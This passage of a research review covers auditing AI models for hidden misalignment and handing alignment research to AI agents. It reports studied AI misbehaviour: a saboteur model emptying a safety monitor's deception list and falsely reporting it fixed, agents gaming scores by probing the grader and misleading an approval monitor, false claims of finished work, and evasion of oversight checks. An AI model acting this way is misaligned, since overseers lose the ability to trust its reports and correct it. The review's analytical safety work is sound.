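The behavioural tools changed how the agent prompted the model. The agent could write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of text outside any conversation. In "scaffolded" versions, a second model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent.

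With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, and the scaffolded versions of user messages and prefilling raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%. The interpretability tools did worse than these on average, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success from interpretability tools, against chat alone |
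|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 percentage points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalty | Down 3.8 points |

The models in the last row were the hardest to audit. Success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

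An extra tool can make an auditing agent worse by distracting it. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Honesty steering lowered its success rate to 22.3%. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In models that cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

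Interpretability made a large difference in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internals.

The comparison may be unfair to interpretability. Most of these behaviours show up in conversation if someone asks the right question, whereas a deceptively aligned model might never show its aims in a test. Sheshadri and colleagues point to another auditing game from 2025 in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. They also think more capable agents may get more out of each tool, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model by late 2026. Even so, it is discouraging that interpretability stopped helping once the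 models were better trained in concealment, because hand-off checks are meant for that situation.

### Catching a saboteur that doesn't hide

A more realistic test used Anthropic's own audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. They mixed these with two harmless versions and asked an auditor to identify which were saboteurs.

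The audit was behavioural. An automated agent tested each model in invented situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure of each saboteur. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the list of phrases the monitor used to detect deception, then reported the problem fixed.

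Working alone, the automated agent caught only one of the three. It nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them, because even the harmless models misbehaved erratically. If AI systems take over more of the reviewing, they could lose evidence in the same way without anyone noticing.

The perfect score comes from only five models, three saboteurs and two harmless ones. A check that catches just 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both about as often. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to evade an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. An auditor might then have to compare average performance over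 many tasks, which the team's agents had not been able to do well.

### Turning activations into words

Researchers keep looking for new interpretability tools because the older ones have limits. Linear probes take little compute, but each detects only one property. Sparse autoencoders were meant to map everything a model represents, but Google DeepMind's team found them disappointing in practical use. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model also got different results, and a feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

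Some newer tools produce words instead. Natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into sentences and back again, are the most readable and also make things up. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is simpler. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each part of a result would change if someone slightly changed each part of an input. Here the input is an activation $h$ at some layer $\ell$, and the result is what the model computes later. Because the grid differs from one context to another, the lens averages it over a large number $N$ of token positions:

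$$\bar J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_{\ell,i}.$$

Multiplying a new activation $h$ by this average gives $\bar J_\ell h$, an estimate of the activation's usual effect on later computation, which researchers can read as a list of tokens. The logit lens skips this multiplication and treats a middle layer as if it already represented information in the same way as the last layer.

A lens like this is meant to reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas", but "Texas" should still appear in the readout.

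Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version from October 2026. Some positions add so much noise that they spoil a plain average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and learns how to weight them. The weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

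This is useful progress, but finding "Texas" is much easier than finding deception, because the researchers know that "Texas" should be there. The lens also relies on what an activation usually does, so it could be less accurate in the rare situations where a deceptive model would depart from its usual behaviour.

### Where interpretability has changed a conclusion

AI auditing agents have contributed to system cards, the reports developers publish with new models to describe their safety tests. For example, one of Anthropic's agents found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which conversations could drift. But that agent worked by prompting the model, so this was a success for automated behavioural testing rather than interpretability.

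Interpretability has had more effect on how far developers can trust such tests. It gave researchers a reason to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on alignment tests. The natural language autoencoder also revealed a model's unwritten suspicions in a test of destructive behaviour in coding, which gave researchers a reason to doubt that test too. Interpretability did not find a hidden aim in either case.

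Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to explain incidents from 2026 in which models attacked real computer systems. These investigations resemble the chocolate omelette case more than a search for an unknown fault, because investigators already know what the model did and when. They can examine its activations at that moment and test whether changing them would have changed the action. Researchers could become very good at explaining known incidents and still fail to detect a dangerous model that has not yet done anything wrong.

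A successful investigation could still change what a developer does next. If a model broke into a system because it misunderstood its task, clearer instructions or tighter permissions may be enough. If it knew it lacked permission and tried to hide the break-in, the developer should also trust it less in other work.

### The cheaper check is getting weaker

Much of what interpretability is meant to reveal still appears in the model's written reasoning, which is far easier to read than its internals. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, no probe was needed to discover one saboteur's goal, because it wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" and then considered whether to behave well in case it was being tested.

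Monitoring of this kind has done quite well against models that try to get around it. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that when researchers tried to train models to reason about harmful tasks undetected, monitors that watched both the reasoning and the outputs still caught them. But in April 2025 it had found that reasoning models don't always accurately report how they reached an answer, and in March 2025 that models could secretly underperform on machine learning research without simple AI monitors detecting it. This last failure matters more than most for automated alignment research, because the sabotage consists of bad research.

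Reading the chain of thought is becoming harder with the newest models, as Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the auditing games described here compares interpretability with reading the chain of thought on the same models, so it is unclear how much of this loss interpretability could make up for.

Developers could start testing now whether an interpretability tool can replace reading a model's written reasoning. While a model still writes out most of its reasoning, researchers can find the places where it mentions a plan, hide that text from the tool and see whether the tool recovers the plan from the activations. The test would favour the tool, since a plan that the model is about to write down may be easier to find in its activations than one it never writes. But a tool that failed even this test would be a poor replacement. The test will become harder to run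 as models write down less of their reasoning.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Goodfire's recent research offers some hope of a faster way to understand neural networks. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

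In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. He thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, which both images contain. Neurons in language models often look confusing for a different reason, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns to detect one thing and then learns to detect related things. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

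Cammarata tested the idea on InceptionV1 by retraining it with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version.

He estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on definitions. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak responses gives more jobs. He says the 90% is only a rough guide, and that he put it back only because early reviewers wanted a number.

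In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has now re-examined the model, and that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Since the model hasn't changed, the increase must come from better tools and a different standard of judgement, and it would help to know how much each contributed.

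Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provide tests that depend less on judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts:

- When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the experts' neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.
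- Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, since telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is fairly easy. The third is stronger evidence, because the description has to capture enough of what the neuron does for the rest of the network to use it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have unrelated meanings.

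Independent work supports part of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, but in both cases it adds the name "John", from John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even simple knowledge is spread out.

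inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raises a problem of scale. It tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error within Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, the share that Goodfire's method keeps is about 18%, not 7.8%, once the count includes an expert that is always active. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself but plans to.

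Even if each neuron is easy to describe, someone still has to work out what hundreds of thousands of them are doing together.

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but combined with one for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world. He doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he also thinks that Goodfire defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that its work does not significantly change the big picture. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably carries over.

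Nanda's point about combinations seems the most important one for a hand-off. Goodfire may well have made it much easier to find out why a model did something, and its descriptions come from AI agents that can work through a whole model. But the share of neurons that are readable is very weak evidence of the share of misaligned models that a check would flag. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2% to 4% unexplained would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

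### Why nobody knows the true sensitivity

Researchers measure sensitivity mostly on faults they have planted, and planting a fault may make it easier to find. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that developed gradually over a whole training run might leave no such mark. In AuditBench, the training method had a large effect on detection. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models that learned from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. Neither it nor any other tool helped much on the models that learned from conversations and were penalized for confessing.

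Models also misbehave without being deliberately trained to. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems. Researchers could test interpretability tools on cases like these, but only where the models' behaviour had already revealed the problem. Nobody knows which misaligned models, if any, behavioural tests miss.

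Even clear bad behaviour can be hard to label. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the model is playing, depending on what the model believes and intends. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A tool that reads beliefs from activations could help with labelling, but researchers would need another way to check that tool.

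In terms of the risk formula, there are measurements of $s$ for planted faults, very little data on $f$, and no measurement of $p$.

The measurements of $s$ are also for the wrong models. If a developer nevertheless used AuditBench's best overall result of 58.0% as the sensitivity and assumed no false alarms, a pass would reduce a 10% risk to 4.5%. With the average result on the hardest models, 22.2%, the risk would fall only to 8.0%. These figures could be too pessimistic, because AuditBench required the agent to name the planted behaviour, while a check only has to detect that something is wrong. But the agent also had ten guesses and knew there was a behaviour to find, which could make the figures too optimistic.

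All 56 models in AuditBench had a fault, and Treutlein and colleagues' game included only two without one, so these results barely constrain $f$. Developers could quickly improve the estimate by running the same audits on many ordinary models and counting the flags. Some flags might be correct, but the total would still show how often a check would delay a hand-off.

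## Which alignment research can be handed to AI without such a check

Developers can hand over research whose results people can test for themselves, even though they don't know how many misaligned models today's interpretability tools would miss. If an AI agent proposes a training method meant to make models lie less, people can apply the method and count the lies on questions the agent never saw. If the method passes this test, the agent's aims matter much less. Agents already do this kind of research well, and in some experiments better than people. They are worse at judging what a result means, and developers need that kind of judgement to decide whether to trust the next model.

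### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy that Leike proposed in 2024. On crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks include identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a research paper implies. It is hard to specify what makes an answer to these tasks good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

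People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they couldn't write down the rule they use. The difficult tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

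| Kind of task | Examples | How people verify the result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a theorem; writing code for an experiment | Check the proof; run the code |
| Fuzzy, easy to judge | Spotting a bus in a photograph; writing readable prose | Look or read, since most people judge these well |
| Fuzzy, hard to judge | Deciding what a test on a planted fault implies about a real model; combining many studies into one estimate of risk | No dependable method |

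Alignment research has more of the hard fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again, but alignment researchers need to know whether a model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, and it isn't safe to test that directly.

Tasks that look crisp can also include work on both sides of the boundary. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and which results to report. These choices are individually small, but together they affect whether the experiment produces meaningful results.

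### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes an experiment that turned a real alignment problem into a crisp one. The problem is that people may have to supervise models much smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, the researchers had a small language model teach a larger, more capable one. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer from only the teacher's labels, which were often wrong.

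The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code on a forum, and their work cost about $18,000.

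The human baseline is rather weak. Two people spent a week tuning known methods and were not asked to invent any, whereas the agents spent 800 hours looking for new ones. But persistence alone doesn't explain the agents' methods. One that scored 0.93 fitted a probe to the student's activations to find a direction that seemed to track the truth, then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. The researchers could see that this helped without first establishing what the probe had found.

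The researchers also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with those methods themselves. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it, at least when the evaluation relies mostly on a score.

People's one important influence on the search was to give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human score. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 454* that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played in the research.

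#### How well the methods transferred

The 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents never saw but could query as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for it. Results on other datasets are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which is still double the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the student already being fairly good at the task.

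The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods and give its original score as 0.78. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97, but it supports the researchers' broader worry that agents find tricks suited to particular models and datasets.

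#### How the agents cheated

The agents cheated in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher.
- They tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that vary a training run, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
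- They extracted correct answers from the scoring system. An agent changed its prediction on one example, left the rest alone and resubmitted. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. One approach was to do this for the five examples that the agent was least sure about.
- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, which revealed whether it worked without any help from the teacher or student.

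The last trick would be good practice in ordinary software work. It counted as cheating only because the experiment was meant to study learning from a weak teacher, and the score didn't capture that purpose.

Limiting the number of submissions hardly helped, because at any practical limit the agents budgeted their attempts more carefully and still cheated. The cheating stopped only when the limit fell to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Dwork and colleagues studied the same problem of reusing a test, except that here the agents exploit the test on purpose. Some shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to look unlike the training data, so Wen and colleagues recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

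Anthropic found and disqualified the cheating entries. People can catch such cheating when the task is narrow and they know what a legitimate solution looks like.

### Ten failures with benchmarks of their own

A study from August 2026, summarised in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, came closer to the everyday work of making models safer. An earlier version of the full report, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

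The researchers chose ten known faults, including flattery, deception, seeking power and leaking private information. For each fault, they picked three to five benchmarks that measured it and a small open model that had it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the fault. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

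$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the $n$th root of their product. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

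The precautions were much better than in April. The agents never saw test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to another benchmark. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor checked that the code matched the description.

On all ten faults, the top method from the agents' search beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of them. They ran the further tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

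When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the results depend heavily on people choosing several good benchmarks for each fault.

#### A lopsided comparison with people

For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the research team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

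But the human researchers submitted one version and never saw how it did, while the agents learned from every attempt, so the later version of the report calls the human methods "one-shot". On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Some of the ideas that failed might have needed only a small fix, which an agent would have had the chance to make.

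Taking the best of about 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in the score had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as an argument for having people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

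In August, the researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human expert's idea and 30 in which agents chose their own direction, and the expert ideas made no measurable difference. Vague directions from people had helped a great deal in April, but in August the agents shared a survey of earlier research and a ranking of every method tried so far. On problems like these, Clark's last human role may already be gone, though people still chose the faults and decided how to measure them.

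#### Cheating, and a model that trained its successor

A monitor read every record of the agents' work, including their chains of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the methods. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating.

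The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. Claude models also did both the research and the monitoring. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents on scientific benchmarks, had three other agents re-examine half of each agent's runs, in case an auditor was lenient toward a model from its own family.

The last experiment in the August study looks more like the plans for automated alignment research. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training, and could do so only by writing training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That version was trained on about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published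 alignment pipelines use.

This is impressive, but the agent was optimising against the audit itself, so the 65% isn't an independent measurement. The researchers also haven't tested whether such improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the main study, the "deception" that the agents reduced means saying something the model knows to be false when under pressure. A model that stops doing this could still be deceptively aligned, and there is no benchmark for deceptive alignment on which agents could improve a model's score.

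### Where there is no score to raise

Outside alignment, too, agents seem better at improving a score than at research in a broader sense. *Automating ML for Science* gave agents 12 hours on each of 20 scientific benchmarks and calls what they did "auto-engineering, not auto-research". Claude Opus 4.6 improved scores by an average of 10.4%, and an agent using GPT-5.4 improved them by 4.4%. On a benchmark of Mars images, for example, Claude replaced the object detector with a better-suited one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4.

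In another of its examples, Claude cut the error of a power-grid model by 64.4%, partly by adding a version of the evaluation measure to the training objective. This is sensible when the measure is what people care about, but in alignment research it would mean the measure could no longer serve as a held-out check.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them had a similar outcome.

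Reviewing what agents produce can be a large job. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed a biased or mistaken impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also often misunderstood the purpose of the score.

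Agents' own reports don't solve this problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that agents oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, which are the ones people most want to delegate.

All this makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters. The figure also doesn't show how much of the work people could safely leave unchecked, because a developer can automate a large share of its tasks while people still make nearly all the difficult judgements.

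### How honest research can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even if no agent sabotages the work, automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside two other ways to fail, in which a deceptively aligned agent corrupts the research or nobody finds a solution. In the second case, people at least know they have failed.

They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people study the next. At every step the research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, people put that agent to work, including on assessing its successor. To make the estimate, someone has to decide what each study implies about the new agent and how strong the combined evidence is. Both tasks are fuzzy, and it is hard to judge whether they have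 been done well.

Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. The paper gives five reasons why agents' mistakes could be harder to find:

1. **Training for approval.** If people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they don't notice.
2. **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.
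3. **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to share the same mistakes.
4. **Volume.** Agents can produce much more research than people, and reviewers who have to hurry catch less. Suppose people catch 80% of 50 errors, leaving ten. With ten times as much research of the same quality, they would have to catch 98% of 500 errors to leave only ten.
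5. **Arguments that people can't follow.** A solution for very capable systems might depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

The first two already have some support. None of the April researchers foresaw how their agents would cheat. On impossible coding tasks, which can be passed only by cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These cases are evidence that agents make errors, but people caught them, so they don't show that the errors escape review. It is plausible that agents' research will contain more undetected errors than human research, but nobody has measured this.

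The third reason can ruin an assessment in which every study is individually sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is misaligned, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless. The risk is then roughly

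$$0.2\times10\%+0.8\times0.01\%\approx2\%,$$

which is nearly 200 times higher. Another hundred studies based on that assumption would barely change the answer.

Scientists usually correct such errors when later experiments expose them. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if the first clear sign of a mistake is a misaligned model that people already rely on.

### Why better interpretability would not be enough

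Bowkis and colleagues treat a probe of a model's internals as a proxy for alignment, alongside honesty tests and experiments on models with planted faults. People still have to judge how much they can infer from the result about the model's behaviour in situations that nobody can test safely, and whether a tool detects natural faults as reliably as planted ones. Several interpretability results can also be wrong together, because the agents that ran the studies may have misread them all in the same way.

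A more basic limitation is that even a perfect interpretability check for hidden aims would not show whether an automated researcher is mistaken. A researcher with no hidden aims would correctly pass the check but could still choose a misleading experiment or trust a bad assumption.

Interpretability still matters. The paper notes that an assessment becomes much simpler when it needs fewer pieces of evidence, and that in the extreme case, a single experiment would be enough. A complete account of a model, which Anthropic once compared to a code review, might come close to being such an experiment, but current tools add one more piece of evidence to weigh.

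The other option is to make agents better at the hard judgements. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Developers could instead use AI-assisted oversight to break a judgement into smaller questions. Some of those questions would still lack clear answers, and developers have no good method for combining answers whose errors are related.

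Anthropic is more hopeful that progress on crisp problems will help with fuzzy ones. If agents found a way to learn from weak teachers in every domain, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzy research. The April results don't yet show such a method, since the best method recovered only 47% of the gap on code.

### Is a capable researcher already too dangerous?

An older objection applies before any of these mistakes can happen. In a 2023 interview with Leike, Filan pointed out that a human-level alignment researcher would have to be smart and creative, make plans with non-obvious steps, and understand misalignment very well. He suggested that this combination might be dangerous in itself. He also asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if people could already align it.

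Leike replied to the second point that much smarter systems would bring new problems. On the danger, he said that which skills would appear first as models improved was an empirical question. He also thought that an AI researcher given only small jobs, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could combine the results.

Filan wasn't fully convinced. A system has to consider the larger aim to suggest a useful next experiment, and choosing research directions is a big part of the work that Leike wanted to automate. Leike thought people could state the larger aim in the prompt without training the model to pursue it.

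The evidence since then is mixed. Small, well-defined jobs have proved useful, as Leike expected. But the April agents did better when they could plan for themselves than when researchers prescribed their workflow, so close control makes agents perform worse, a drawback Leike had been willing to accept.

The order in which skills have appeared is less reassuring, because agents have become capable hackers before becoming trustworthy alignment researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the NeurIPS authors rejected both pieces of open-ended research. This doesn't rule out giving agents crisp tasks, but they need tight access restrictions even when people can verify everything they produce.

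### Conditions for handing over more

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts many of these dangers but still thinks automation is worth attempting. He argues in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time. In a later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he says that people are slow and few, so without automation developers might have to hold back frontier AI development very firmly.

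His milestone is a system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from Leike's March 2022 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Once developers have one, they can do at least as well as they would have with human labour alone, and much faster.

AI agents need to be able to do the research, and people need to be able to evaluate it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating the output, meaning the research itself, from evaluating the process that produced it. Interpretability belongs mostly to the second kind. He would automate empirical research first and use it to test and improve both kinds of evaluation. Much of that research could involve experiments with measurable results, the area of the field where agents have done best. He separately considers how the plan would have to change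 if the agents might be deceptively aligned.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, addressed the same problem in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* in February 2025. Bowkis and colleagues drew on his essay, Carlsmith's essay and an earlier proposal by Leike to sketch a typical plan. In that plan, developers first confirm that the initial agents are not pursuing hidden aims. They then build a safety case for each new generation, handing over more of the research as they go. Finally, they give agents primary responsibility once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

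For a crisp task, a score can show that the third condition is met. For fuzzy tasks, people would have to establish that agents outperform them at work that people can't reliably evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests in which someone already knows the answer. Developers could give agents the records of a finished research project, published too recently for the agents to have learned about it, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. They could also use questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert can't, then measure how much AI assistance helps the non-expert.

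Their most direct proposal is to have one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team catches would show how well it can detect flawed research, roughly as sensitivity does for an interpretability tool. This measure would have a similar weakness, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But the test needs no advance in interpretability, and a developer could run it before deciding how much unverified research to rely on.

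## Choosing the order and dividing people, computing power and time

Plenty of interpretability work produces results that people can test, such as predictions of when a neuron will respond. AI has done some of this work since 2023 and has made certain tasks more than a hundred times cheaper. But the best order of work depends on how much sooner a team finishes a whole research programme with AI's help, which is harder to establish.

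### What automatic labelling costs and how often it fails

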